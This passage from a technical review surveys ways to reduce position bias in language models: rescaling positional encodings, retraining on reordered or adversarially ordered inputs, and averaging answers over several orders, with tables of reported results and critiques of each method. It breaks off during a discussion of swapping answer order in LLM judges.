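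*rᵢ* = 1.2 + 0.6 × (*i* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

The heads that already work well change least. A distance of 3,000 becomes 2,500 in the first head and 1,667 in the last.

With ten passages, Ms-PoE raised Vicuna-7B's average accuracy over five positions from 61.1% to 65.0% and cut the position gap from 7.4 to 4.2 points. On lookup in 50 pairs of random strings, the average rose from 36% to 80%. Assigning the same ratios to heads at random did not help, which suggests that the ranking of heads matters. But the method is sensitive to its settings. Widening the range of ratios to between 1 and 2 made the model less accurate than the unmodified one, and Zhang and colleagues chose 1.2 to 1.8 after trying several ranges on the same task and model.

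A method from June 2026 replaces the hand-picked range with a search. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling*, give each layer one factor between 1 and 2 and use it for all the heads in that layer. With 32 layers and 11 possible values, there are 11³² combinations, far too many to test. They therefore require the factors to follow a smooth curve through the layers, which four control points define:

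B(*u*) = (1 − *u*)³P₀ + 3(1 − *u*)²*u*P₁ + 3(1 − *u*)*u*²P₂ + *u*³P₃

Here *u* runs from 0 to 1, and each layer's factor is the height of the curve at that layer. For example, if the four points are evenly spaced and have heights 1.0, 1.8, 1.8 and 1.2, the factor halfway through the layers is 1.625. This leaves about 15 billion combinations.

A genetic algorithm searches for the best curve, starting with 32 candidates. It scores each by the model's accuracy on 200 sample questions, with the gold item placed at the start, middle and end of the prompt. Accuracy at the end counts for half the score, because shrinking distances tends to improve accuracy at early positions and reduce it at late ones. The algorithm then keeps the best curves, alters or combines their control points to make new curves, and repeats the process.

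The next table shows percentage accuracy on another 500 questions. The averages are calculated from the scores Lv and colleagues list for each position.

| Model and test | Average before | Average after | Position gap before | Position gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, 10 passages | 59.9 | 63.6 | 15.0 | 10.4 |
| StableBeluga-7B, 10 passages | 62.8 | 63.8 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 20 passages | 63.0 | 66.4 | 10.8 | 6.6 |
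| Vicuna-7B, lookup in 50 pairs | 79.6 | 92.1 | 23.6 | 11.6 |
| StableBeluga-7B, lookup in 50 pairs | 54.0 | 75.8 | 73.6 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, lookup in 150 pairs | 95.0 | 97.1 | 11.2 | 6.6 |

The paper's headline result is a gain of up to 11.2% on lookup. That is Vicuna's gain over a printed baseline average of 80.9, which doesn't match the listed scores. StableBeluga gained almost twice as much. The improvements on passages are much smaller. With ten passages, Vicuna scored 63.5% with Ms-PoE, practically the same as with the new method. Ms-PoE's gain on lookup was under 4 points in this comparison, compared with 44 points in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where the unmodified Vicuna started from a much lower score.

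Lv and colleagues also applied the factors they had found on passages, unchanged, to ordinary long-text tasks. On four sets of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, Vicuna's average rose from 42.8% to 45.5% and Qwen2.5's from 58.7% to 62.7%. On seven other tasks, mostly summarising and answering questions, each model's average score rose by about 2 points. Most of Vicuna's gain there came from a single task, answering questions about research papers, and its score for summarising television scripts fell from 18.4 to 14.4. Scores on a general-knowledge exam dropped by less than a point.

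### Stretching the distances instead

Zehle and Aßenmacher (2026), in *Can Calibration of Positional Encodings Enhance Long Context Utilization?*, changed position numbers in the opposite direction. Their framework, CALIOPE, keeps the tokens in order but inserts gaps in the numbering between passages, so tokens appear further apart than they are. A token at place *t* gets the number

Φ(*t*) = *t* + *c*(*m*)

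where *m* is the number of the passage it belongs to and *c* is the total of the gaps so far. One version, Moses, inserts a single gap of 10,000 halfway through the list. The Decay version inserts large gaps near the start that shrink towards the end, and Hourglass makes the largest gaps in the middle. They chose the sizes without tuning.

The main test used 100 passages (about 16,000 tokens), and another language model judged the answers. The table shows percent accuracy by the position of the gold passage.

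| Model and numbering | First | 20% | Middle | 80% | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, normal | 27.5 | 31.5 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Moses | 50.1 | 50.7 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, normal | 56.9 | 50.9 | 53.1 | 51.9 | 56.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, Moses | 54.4 | 51.4 | 51.9 | 52.3 | 55.1 |

Llama's position gap fell from 17 points to 2, and its accuracy rose at every position. Qwen's gap narrowed by about 2 points, mostly because its accuracy fell at the beginning and end. Hourglass also raised Llama's accuracy, but it strongly biased both models toward late passages.

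The results reversed when a question required two facts from different parts of the text. With 8,000 tokens of irrelevant material, Moses raised Qwen's accuracy from 25.3% to 38.3% and lowered Llama's from 12.5% to 10.8%. When the prompt contained only the two relevant facts, Hourglass cut Qwen's accuracy from 68.1% to 54.8% and Llama's from 34.5% to 16.4%. So the answer to the question in the paper's title is yes for some combinations of model and task. Zehle and Aßenmacher recommend normal numbering for short prompts.

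The Llama result is hard to explain if fading with distance is the main problem. Moses puts the first 50 passages 10,000 places further from the question, which should make them harder to use, yet accuracy with the gold passage first almost doubled. Accuracy also rose for passages in the second half, whose distance from the question didn't change. Zhang and colleagues' finding that different ratios favour different ends of the prompt still supports some role for distance. But changing the position numbers can evidently help for other reasons, so its success is weak evidence for the theory behind it.

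### Position signals outside the encoding

Changing the encoding also doesn't remove the position information that comes from causal attention. A token's place determines how many tokens it can attend to, and this leaves a trace in the token's vector. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, tested whether the trace matters by having Mistral-7B look up an answer in a list of 50 pairs of strings. In some early layers, they stopped the pair containing the answer from attending to almost everything before it, so that in later layers it would resemble the first pair in the list. Attention to that pair in layers 15 to 20 then rose at every position, and in the middle of the list it came close to the level at the start. Giving the pair the position numbers of the first or last pair had no such effect.

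They next looked for the trace in individual channels. A channel is one entry in the list of numbers, and a 7-billion-parameter model typically has around 4,000. The search goes as follows:

1. Feed the model 2,000 random strings and average each channel's value at each position.
2. Keep the channels whose average steadily rises or steadily falls with position in more than a quarter of the layers, and of these take the ten smoothest.
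3. Scale each of the ten in turn on 100 sample lookup prompts, and choose the channel and the scaling factor *s* that give the lowest error.

Scaling the channel everywhere made the models unstable. The method therefore changes only the calculation by which the last token reads the rest of the prompt, and only in the middle layers. If *f* multiplies the chosen channel by *s* and leaves the others alone, the last token's query and the keys it meets become

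query = W_Q · *f*(*h*_last), key of token *j* = W_K · *f*(*h*ⱼ)

where *h* is a token's list of numbers and W_Q and W_K are the model's learned matrices. In Mistral the choice was channel 213 with *s* = 0, which simply erases it. In Llama-2-7B it was channel 2,393 with *s* = −1, which reverses it.

With 20 passages, average accuracy rose from 31.3% to 40.6% for Llama-2-7B and from 28.0% to 34.6% for Gemma-7B. Mistral and Qwen1.5, which started near 60%, gained about 1.5 points. Results varied far more on lookup in 140 pairs. The table shows average accuracy in percent and includes Yu and colleagues' test of Ms-PoE.

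| Model | Unmodified | Ms-PoE | One channel scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 82.3 | 0.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 79.6 | 2.2 | 92.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.2 | 95.0 | 94.2 |
| Vicuna-7B-16k | 20.0 | 32.3 | 31.1 |
| Vicuna-13B-16k | 62.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 55.6 | 57.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 71.0 | 56.7 | 53.9 |

With Ms-PoE's default ratios, two models could no longer do the task. Mistral also couldn't produce normal answers with them, so its figure comes from a ratio of 1.2 in every head. Channel scaling was safer but harmed Llama-2-13B, whose accuracy fell from 74.2% to 41.2% when the gold pair came first. Yu and colleagues think the channel mainly carries a preference for the start of the prompt, so weakening it would move attention towards later text and hurt a model that didn't favour the start too strongly. On 16 general long-text tasks, the average changed by 0 to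 1.3 points.

### What the corrections cost

None of these methods works on a commercial model whose developer gives outsiders only its text output. Using them on an open model requires changing the code that computes attention or position and choosing settings for each model. The table compares the methods' other drawbacks and largest tests. The timings for Ms-PoE come from Lv and colleagues and Yu and colleagues, and contradict the original claim that it adds no overhead. Ms-PoE has to compute attention twice, first to rank the heads and then to answer.

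| Method | Extra time per prompt | Setup for each model | Most passages tested | Most string pairs tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention calibration | Extra runs in proportion to the number of passages | Choice of *T* | 20 | Not tested |
| Ms-PoE | 45 to 86% with passages | None by default, but some models need other ratios | 20 | 150 |
| Single-channel scaling | 7% with passages, 45% on lookup | About 10 minutes on one GPU | 20 | 140 |
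| Layer-specific scaling | None | 3 to 4 hours on four GPUs | 20 | 150 |
| CALIOPE | Not reported | None, since the gaps are untuned | 100 | Not tested |

Layer-specific scaling is the most practical method for a model that will answer many questions, because all of its extra work is done before the first question. Its passage tests used at most 20 passages, so its effect on lists of 50 or 100 is unknown.

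The accuracy tests also lag behind current models. Even the 2026 papers used open models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Li and colleagues measured only small gaps in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which leaves much less to correct. Yu and colleagues had already noted that Qwen2.5 was nearly perfect at retrieval, and that their method might not improve it on the standard tests.

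## Training the model to ignore position

Corrections to attention or position numbers leave a model's learned weights unchanged. Retraining changes the weights, so it requires access to them, but it adds no computation per answer. The argument for retraining is that models learn position bias from their training data, so training them on different data should remove it.

### Evidence that models learn the bias

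Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, tested this claim by producing the bias from scratch. They trained three small language models, the largest with about 1 billion parameters, on lists of 64 nouns. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. Models trained on it recalled nearly everything but tended to begin with the first items. The other task, repeating only the last one to seven items, produced a preference for the end. When the two smaller models learned both tasks together, their accuracy on the whole list followed the familiar U-shape. The largest model's accuracy stayed nearly perfect, though it started its recall from both ends.

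The models needed the last items more often in training, which explains their preference for the end. The first items were no more useful than the middle ones, so the training data don't explain the preference for the start. Salvatore and colleagues attribute this preference mainly to reading in one direction, which fits the theories about causal attention. An older type of network that also works from left to right showed the same preference, while T5, which reads its input in both directions, did not. Balanced training data may therefore leave some preference for the start.

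Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, varied where the answer appeared in the training data. They studied retrieval models, which turn a query and each document into lists of numbers and rank the documents by their similarity to the query. They split Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and had GPT-4o-mini write queries that only one part could answer. They then trained eight models of different designs on about 41,000 examples, with the answer always in the first part, always in the middle, always in the last, or spread evenly across all three.

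All eight models ranked documents best when the answer appeared in the same part of the document as in their training data. On a ranking score from 0 to 1, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.67 on answers near the start of a document after training on answers at the beginning, and 0.42 after training on answers at the end. For answers far into the document, the scores were 0.41 and 0.70, respectively. Training on answers spread evenly across positions reduced sensitivity to position by 56 to 87%, where sensitivity is the percentage drop in score from a model's best position to its worst. This reduction is relative to the worst of three versions trained on deliberately lopsided data, so the benefit over ordinary training data is probably smaller.

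Training data can set the direction of the bias only if the model's architecture gives it some signal for position. When the researchers disabled the position encoding in BERT, a model that reads in both directions, it no longer learned a preference for either end from lopsided data.

These results apply only partly to models that write text. These retrieval models encode a document as one list of numbers without seeing the query, while a text-writing model processes the passages and the question in one prompt and can attend to particular words as it answers. "Position" here also means a place within one document rather than a place among passages. Yu, Han and Park passed the retrieved documents to Qwen3-8B, and its answers were worst where the retrieval model was worst. But they kept Qwen3-8B fixed, so this shows the harm from a biased retrieval model, not where Qwen3-8B's own bias comes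 from.

*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracks Hunyuan-A13B, a language model, through further training on long texts. In prompts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model at first had difficulty predicting the correct answer when the relevant fact lay 30 to 80% of the way through. More training greatly reduced this difficulty without any change to the architecture. The study didn't isolate the effect of where facts appeared in the training texts, so the improvement might come from training on long texts in general.

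### Shuffled copies and hidden facts

The simplest method is to train on several copies of each example, each with the passages in a different order and the answer unchanged. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a 2024 version of this method in *Towards Order Fairness*. They trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on each of five tasks, using either 2,000 examples or eight shuffled copies of each. They measured consistency as the share of a question's eight orders that produced the most common answer to that question.

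Shuffled copies raised consistency in 12 of the 15 comparisons, by 2.7 points on average over all 15. They lowered accuracy in 14 of the 15, by an average of 4.8 points. Accuracy fell most for Llama-3.2-3B on questions with five passages, from 73.7% to 58.1%, and consistency also fell. Chu and colleagues argue that this kind of training pushes a model towards answers that are the same in every order but wrong. Overfitting may also contribute, because each pass through the data repeats the same 2,000 answers eight times. The evenly spread data for retrieval models had no such repetition, and the average score held up.

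*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* introduced information-intensive training in 2024, which avoids the repetition by generating new questions. Each question depends on a short segment placed at random in a long text, so position doesn't help the model find the answer. The training covers both finding a single fact and reasoning over several. It is an early method, and its main drawback is that it requires generating and training on a large amount of long text.

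### Learning from the favourable position

In *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) need only a few hundred questions because the model itself provides the training signal. They noticed that its answers from good and bad positions often differ at just a few tokens. Asked about the first orca in captivity, one model correctly named Wanda when the gold passage was among the first four of 20, but named Moby Doll when it was fifth or later. The answers were identical up to the name. When the researchers corrected such a token by hand, the model could usually continue correctly.

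Their method, Pos2Distill, first has the model answer each question with the gold passage in first place. It then moves the gold passage elsewhere and trains the model to give that same answer the same probabilities, token by token. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

loss = Σ αᵢⱼ · KL( P₀(answer *j* | gold first) ‖ P(answer *j* | gold at *i*) ) + λ · anchor

- P₀ is the original model, which stays fixed, and P is the model in training.
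- KL measures the mismatch between their probabilities for the next token. It is the sum of P₀ · log(P₀/P) over all possible tokens, and is zero when the two agree.
- αᵢⱼ gives more weight to positions where the average mismatch is large and, within a position, to the questions with the largest mismatch.
- The anchor term penalises the model for getting worse when the gold passage is first, and λ sets how much this counts.

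Suppose that when the gold passage comes first, the original model gives the token that begins "Wanda" a probability of 0.9 and the token that begins "Moby" 0.1. When the gold passage is tenth, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, and the mismatch is 0.55. If training moves the second pair to 0.8 and 0.2, the mismatch falls to 0.04. Tokens whose probabilities are already similar for both positions add almost nothing to the mismatch, so training mainly corrects the few tokens that decide the answer.

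The table shows what each part of the method adds for Qwen1.5-7B, in percent accuracy with 20 passages.

| Training | Gold 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Average | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 57.3 | 56.9 | 57.3 | 60.9 | 61.2 | 16.7 |
| Copying the text of the good answers | 61.7 | 58.7 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 61.9 | 60.2 | 3.2 |
| Matching probabilities | 61.7 | 64.3 | 65.6 | 66.4 | 67.6 | 65.1 | 5.9 |
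| Adding the weights α | 64.5 | 66.5 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 66.7 | 3.3 |
| Adding the anchor | 69.9 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 68.4 | 2.6 |

Copying the text closes most of the gap, but mainly by making performance much worse at the best position, so the gap alone is a poor guide to choosing a method. The full method still loses 3.7 points when the gold passage comes first, and gains about 10 when it is in the middle. It used 300 questions, each with the gold passage moved to four other positions. The training requires knowing which passage is gold, and if the original answer is wrong, the model can learn the same mistake at every position.

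### Training against the worst order

Random shuffling mostly shows a model orders it can already handle. PEARL, a method from Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, looks for the harmful ones. It deals with worked examples placed in the prompt before a question, not with passages. There are too many orders to search during training, so a second and smaller network learns to propose bad ones. The two networks have opposite aims:

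min over the language model, max over the proposer, of (language model's loss − β · entropy)

The proposer gets a higher reward when its order makes the language model perform worse, and the language model then trains on that order. The entropy term, with strength β, keeps the proposer's orders definite. Without it, the proposer could make the task harder by blending the examples together instead of reordering them. The proposer is discarded after training.

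Chen and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on 13 tasks and tested it on four others. The table gives average scores, mostly based on overlap with a reference answer. "Worst" is the score when each question comes with its most harmful order, found by trying every order.

| Training | 2 examples, average | 2, worst | 4 examples, average | 4, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.3 | 49.4 | 59.7 | 30.6 |
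| Random shuffling | 57.5 | 48.6 | 57.7 | 31.8 |
| PEARL | 62.9 | 56.4 | 63.1 | 39.6 |

Shuffling hardly changed the worst score here either. PEARL raised it by 7 to 9 points and also improved the average, which is unusual for a method that trains on the worst case. But the trained model is still far from order-invariant. With four examples, the worst order lowers its score by 23.5 points, compared with 29.1 after ordinary training.

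### Rewarding agreement between orders

Supervised training gives the model an answer to imitate, while reinforcement learning scores answers the model writes itself. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to one prompt and calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Ordinary GRPO treats two orders of the same question as unrelated prompts, so it never compares answers across the orders.

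Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, put all the orders of a question into one group. For two options they use both orders. For four options they use five of the 24: the four rotations, which put every option in every place once, and the reverse order. Each answer receives

reward = accuracy + length + format + λ · consistency

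Accuracy is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Length and format are small adjustments of 0.1 and 0.3. With four options, consistency is +1 if the answer matches the group's most common choice and −1 otherwise. Answers are compared by the option's content, not its letter. With two options, consistency is +1 if a pair of answers, one from each order, agree. The researchers set λ to 1.

The choice of λ matters more than it might seem. Leaving out length and format, the rewards with four options are as follows.

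| Answer | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and the most common choice | +1.5 | +2 | +3 |
| Right, but not the most common | +0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong, but the most common choice | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Wrong, and not the most common | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |

At λ = 1, if a model is usually wrong about a question, training does not push it towards the right answer over the wrong one it prefers. At λ = 2, training strengthens its preference for that wrong answer, the same failure that Chu and colleagues suspected in shuffled copies. In practice, doubling λ from 1 to 2 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.5 points on the three four-option test sets.

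Zheng and colleagues tested every possible order of the options on seven sets of questions. In four sets, the model picks the better of two responses, and the other three are four-option exams. The table shows average consistency in percent. For two options, this is 100 minus the flip rate, and for four, it is the share of the 24 orders in which the model makes its most common choice.

| Model and task | Unmodified | Ordinary GRPO | Permutation-aware GRPO |
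|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, two options | 28.5 | 74.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, two options | 61.5 | 77.3 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, two options | 78.7 | 86.6 | 87.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, four options | 63.8 | 75.2 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, four options | 74.2 | 81.4 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, four options | 81.0 | 87.9 | 88.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary GRPO, which only rewards good answers. Comparing the orders adds between 0.5 and 6.5 points, with the smallest gain for the largest model. The trained Llama also wrote out its reasoning before answering, while the unmodified one answered directly. With reasoning, the unmodified Llama already reaches 63.6% on two options. Training still raises consistency from 28.5% to 75.6% when both models answer directly.

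Chu and colleagues' own remedy, dual group advantage optimization, applies reinforcement learning to passages and worked examples. The model answers each question once in each of eight orders and gets a reward *r* of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. With *g* as the average reward for that question and *b* as the average for the whole batch of questions, the advantage before a final rescaling is

α · (*g* − *b*) + (1 − α) · (*r* − *g*)

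The first part is meant to reward questions that the model gets right in many orders, and the second to reward right answers within a question. But the experiments use α = 0.5, which makes *g* cancel out and leaves ½(*r* − *b*). Every right answer in the batch therefore gets the same credit, however stable the model is on that question. Unlike ordinary GRPO, this method still gives credit when the model answers a question correctly in all eight orders. That alone could help keep those answers stable.

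The gains were modest. Compared with training on the 2,000 unshuffled examples, accuracy rose in all 15 comparisons, by an average of 1.2 points, and consistency rose in 14, by an average of 0.9 points. Training on shuffled copies increased consistency more but reduced accuracy.

### Beyond the training conditions

The tests on longer lists matter most because a model that has learned only the orderings in its training set would be of little use.

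| Method and model | Trained with | Longest test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pos2Distill, Mistral-7B | 20 passages | 50 passages | Position gap of 3.0 points, against 17.8 without training |
| PEARL, Llama3-8B | 5 worked examples | 64 worked examples | Average score of 70.4, against 68.1 with ordinary training |
| Dual group optimization, Llama-3.2-3B | 5 passages | 32 passages | Accuracy 26% higher than with shuffled copies |
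| Permutation-aware GRPO, three models | 2 or 4 options | 2 or 4 options | Longer lists not tested |

Pos2Distill has the best evidence for reducing position bias among passages. It raised Mistral's average accuracy with 50 passages from 63.1% to 67.2%. In larger models given 30 passages, it cut the position gap from 8.1 to 3.4 points for Qwen2.5-14B and from 7.0 to 3.8 for Qwen2.5-32B. A variant for questions that need several passages trains the model on reasoning it wrote when the relevant passages were together at the end. After training on one set of such questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 58.3% of a different set exactly right, compared with 50.9% for the best competing method.

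PEARL improved worst-order scores by 24 to 40% on the longer prompts, where tests can cover only a fraction of the possible orders. Chen and colleagues suggest that the method would also work for documents, but they did not test this.

The evidence for dual group optimization is weaker than it looks from the 26% figure, because shuffled copies had already done badly on that task with five passages. Chu and colleagues also report that the stability carries over to other tasks, but they measure it by dividing consistency by accuracy. That ratio can rise just because accuracy falls, so a higher ratio can't show that the model improved.

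Permutation-aware GRPO shows that training can carry over poorly to other kinds of change, even when the number of options stays the same. In training, an option's letter and position always changed together. On one set of two-option questions, the trained Llama was 87.2% consistent when both changed, 66.9% when only the position changed, and 62.8% when only the letter changed.

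## Averaging answers over several orders

Unlike retraining, averaging works even on commercial models that return only text. The user asks the same question in several orders and combines the answers, which leaves the model itself as biased as before. Each extra order requires another call to the model, and most research on averaging has tried to reduce the number of calls.

### All the orders, or some of them

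Let P_π(*o*) be the probability a model gives to option *o* when the *K* options appear in the order π. The full average is

average(*o*) = (1 / *K*!) · Σ P_π(*o*), summed over all *K*! orders.

Averaging a model's answers over every order of the options gives a result that is exactly independent of the original order, whatever biases the model has, because shuffling the options beforehand changes only the order in which the answers are added up. But ten options have 3,628,800 orders, so at a hundredth of a second per prompt, one question would take about ten hours. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, ran all 24 orders on questions with four options but not all 120 on questions with five, because of the computation required.

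Averaging over a random sample of orders takes less compute than using every order, and the expected result is the same. A second run draws different orders, though, so the result isn't exactly invariant to order. If a model picks an option in 60% of all orders, that option's share in 20 random orders has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so close decisions can change from run to run.

Rotation chooses the orders systematically by moving the first option to the end for each new prompt. The list A, B, C becomes B, C, A and then C, A, B, so a list of *K* options needs *K* prompts to put every option in every place once. Two options have only two orders, so averaging over the rotations is the same as averaging over all orders. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) applies this to a model that judges two answers. The model scores both answers in both orders, and each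 answer's final score is the average of its scores.

Suppose a model would choose option X over option Y 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1) if it had no position bias, but its bias multiplies the odds of choosing whichever option comes first by 4.

| | Odds of X against Y | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|
| X shown first | 1.5 × 4 = 6 | 86% |
| Y shown first | 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375 | 27% |
| Average of the log-odds | √(6 × 0.375) = 1.5 | 60% |
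| Plain average of the probabilities | 1.3 | 56% |

The model's answer flips between the two orders, but both averages choose X. Averaging the logarithms recovers the original 60% exactly, because the factor of 4 helps each option once. The plain average gives X too small a margin. If the factor were 4 for X and 2 for Y, even averaging the logarithms would give X too large a margin.

### What rotation leaves out

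Averaging over rotations cancels a preference for a position, but not every effect of which options are adjacent, because rotation leaves most neighbours the same. Zhang (2026), in *IJev*, counts the orders that rotation leaves out. The *K*! orders of *K* options fall into (*K* − 1)! groups, each containing the rotations of one order, and rotation averaging uses only one group. There are two groups for three options and 362,880 for ten. Shuffling the input usually makes the method average over a different group, so its answer can change.

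Zhang tested five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on five sets of questions. One shuffle changed 8 to 60% of the answers when the model was given a single order. It still changed 1 to 39% after rotation averaging, which included a correction for favoured positions.

Sorting the options alphabetically before building the prompt also gives exact invariance, because the model receives the same prompt whatever order the options arrived in. This gives a flip rate of zero with only one call, but the option that comes first alphabetically keeps the full advantage of first place. A flip rate of zero therefore doesn't prove that a method has removed the bias. Averaging over rotations of the sorted list is better, since it is still invariant and also cancels a constant preference for any position.

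Zhang's method covers more of the groups. It scores each option alone to get a starting order, averages over that order's rotations, re-sorts the options by the result and repeats. The final answer is the average over 20 rounds. Each model's mean accuracy was 0 to 1.8 points higher than with ordinary rotation averaging, for about 20 times the computation. Calibration, meaning how well the stated probabilities match the actual rate of correct answers, improved more clearly, with gains in all 25 combinations of model and question set. Most of the improvement in the probability given to the correct option came within five to ten rounds.

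### A shortlist before the rotations

With 20 options, rotation averaging makes the model read 20 lists of 20. Runoff, a method from Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, shortens the lists first:

1. Ask the model about each option alone: is this the correct answer? Convert the odds of "yes" into shares that sum to one.
2. Keep the options with the highest shares until they hold at least 99% of the total and there are at least three of them.
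3. Rank these finalists by their shares and show them to the model in every rotation of that ranking.
4. Average the log-probabilities and choose the option with the highest result.

No prompt in this procedure depends on the original order, so the answer can't depend on it. The proof assumes that no two finalists have equal shares and that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Two commercial decision models did not meet the second assumption, and their answers still flipped on 0.9% and 1.4% of questions.

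For *m* finalists, the model reads *K* + *m*² options instead of *K*². With 20 options and four finalists, it reads 36 instead of 400.

Leaving out the weak options also removes a source of bias. Huang and colleagues kept the three strongest options in the same positions, with the same letters, and shuffled only the other 17. This changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers, almost as many as the 17.8% that changed when they shuffled all 20. Options the model would almost never choose can evidently affect its choice among the others.

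The next table averages over five sets of questions with 3 to 20 options. The flip rates come from one shuffle per question.

| | Qwen3-8B, accuracy | Flip rate | Gemma 4 12B, accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 63.5 | 22.8 | 73.0 | 14.4 |
| Rotation averaging | 66.8 | 11.6 | 73.8 | 7.1 |
| Runoff | 65.8 | 0.0 | 72.2 | 0.0 |

Runoff is less accurate than rotation averaging, by 1.0 and 1.6 points, and on Gemma it also scores below a single prompt. It does worst on hard exam questions that require reasoning, where judging an option without seeing the others more often removes the correct one. For Qwen3-8B, the shortlist included the correct answer about 90% of the time across the five sets.

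The rotations in step 3 add computation, but they also improve accuracy. When the researchers showed the finalists only once, in ranked order, the flip rate was still zero but average accuracy over both models fell from 69.0% to 67.3%. Accuracy probably fell because one option always gets the favoured place, as with alphabetical order.

### Ranked lists

When a model sorts a list instead of choosing from it, there is no single probability to average. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in another paper called *Found in the Middle*, introduced permutation self-consistency for this case. The method has the model rank the list 20 times, shuffling it before each, and looks for the ranking closest to all 20 results. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite order. For instance, if the model returns B-C-A, C-B-A and B-A-C, the closest ranking is B-C-A, which disagrees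 with each of the others on one pair.

The method raised GPT-3.5's correlation with the correct order from 0.64 to 0.75 and GPT-4's from 0.84 to 0.90 when the models sorted ten arithmetic expressions by value. The gains were smaller on ranking search results, averaging about 2% for GPT-3.5 and 5% for GPT-4. RankVicuna, an open model trained on shuffled lists, gained only 0.4%. Five shuffles gave about two thirds of the benefit of 20.

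Tang, Zhang and colleagues prove that the result approaches the true ranking as the number of shuffles grows, but their proof makes the generous assumption that each of the model's rankings gets a random part of the list right and scrambles the rest at random. Every pair then has a better than even chance of being in the right order, so the probability that the majority gets it wrong shrinks exponentially with the number of shuffles. If a model misjudges the same pair in most orders, more shuffles make that mistake more certain. The method is also not exactly invariant to input order, because it draws its orders at random.

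### Measuring the preference once

PriDe, from Zheng and colleagues, avoids repeating every question. They had found large and fairly stable preferences for certain answer letters. On a broad exam with four options, the open model llama-30B scored 68.2% when the correct answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. If a model has the same preference on every question, a few questions are enough to measure it. PriDe assumes that

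observed probability of letter *i* ∝ prior(*i*) × belief(option shown under *i*)

where the prior is the model's preference for the letter and its place, and the belief is its opinion of the option itself. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each in all *K* rotations.
2. For each of these questions, average the logarithm of every letter's probability over the rotations. Each option has appeared under each letter once, so the beliefs add the same amount to every letter. Converting the averages back into shares gives the prior.
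3. Average the priors over the sampled questions.
4. Ask each remaining question once, and divide the probability of each letter by its prior.

Suppose the prior is 40% for A and 20% for each other letter, and the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. Dividing each probability by its prior and rescaling to 100% gives 25, 37.5, 25 and 12.5%, so the answer changes from A to B. With four options and a 5% sample, the method needs an average of 1.15 calls per question instead of four.

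The equation also requires that the order doesn't change the model's belief about an option, and that the prior doesn't depend on which option appears where. The boldest step is the third, which applies one average prior to every question. Zheng and colleagues supported this step by showing that samples of 2 to 20% of the questions gave similar priors across their 20 models. They also found that priors measured in one subject reduced bias in others, though accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the subjects were very different. PriDe needs the letters' probabilities. GPT-3.5-Turbo returned only text, so they estimated these probabilities by sampling 100 answers.

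The methods compare as follows for a question with ten options.

| Method | Prompts per question | Exactly order-invariant? |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 3,628,800 | Yes |
| Random orders | Any number | No |
| Rotations of the order received | 10 | No, except with two options |
| Rotations of a sorted list | 10 | Yes |
| Runoff | 10 on single options, then usually 3 or more short lists | Yes |
| PriDe | 1, after the sample | No |

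PriDe's answers can still change when the options are reordered, because it uses only one order for most questions and removes only the average preference. Later tests of PriDe and the other methods on a single model offer evidence on whether one prior fits every question.

### Swapping hides how well a judge discriminates

Developers often rank models by having other models, called judges, pick the better of two answers. Asking in both orders and averaging is a standard precaution. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, show that it makes a biased judge look less responsive to quality than it is. They model the judge as

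probability of choosing the first answer = σ(γ*x* + β), with σ(*y*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*y*))

Here *x* is how much better the first answer is than the second, γ is the judge's sensitivity to quality, and β is its preference for the first place. Now follow one answer with a quality advantage of *x* through both orders. Its average chance of winning is

½ · [σ(γ*x* + β) + σ(γ*x* − β)]

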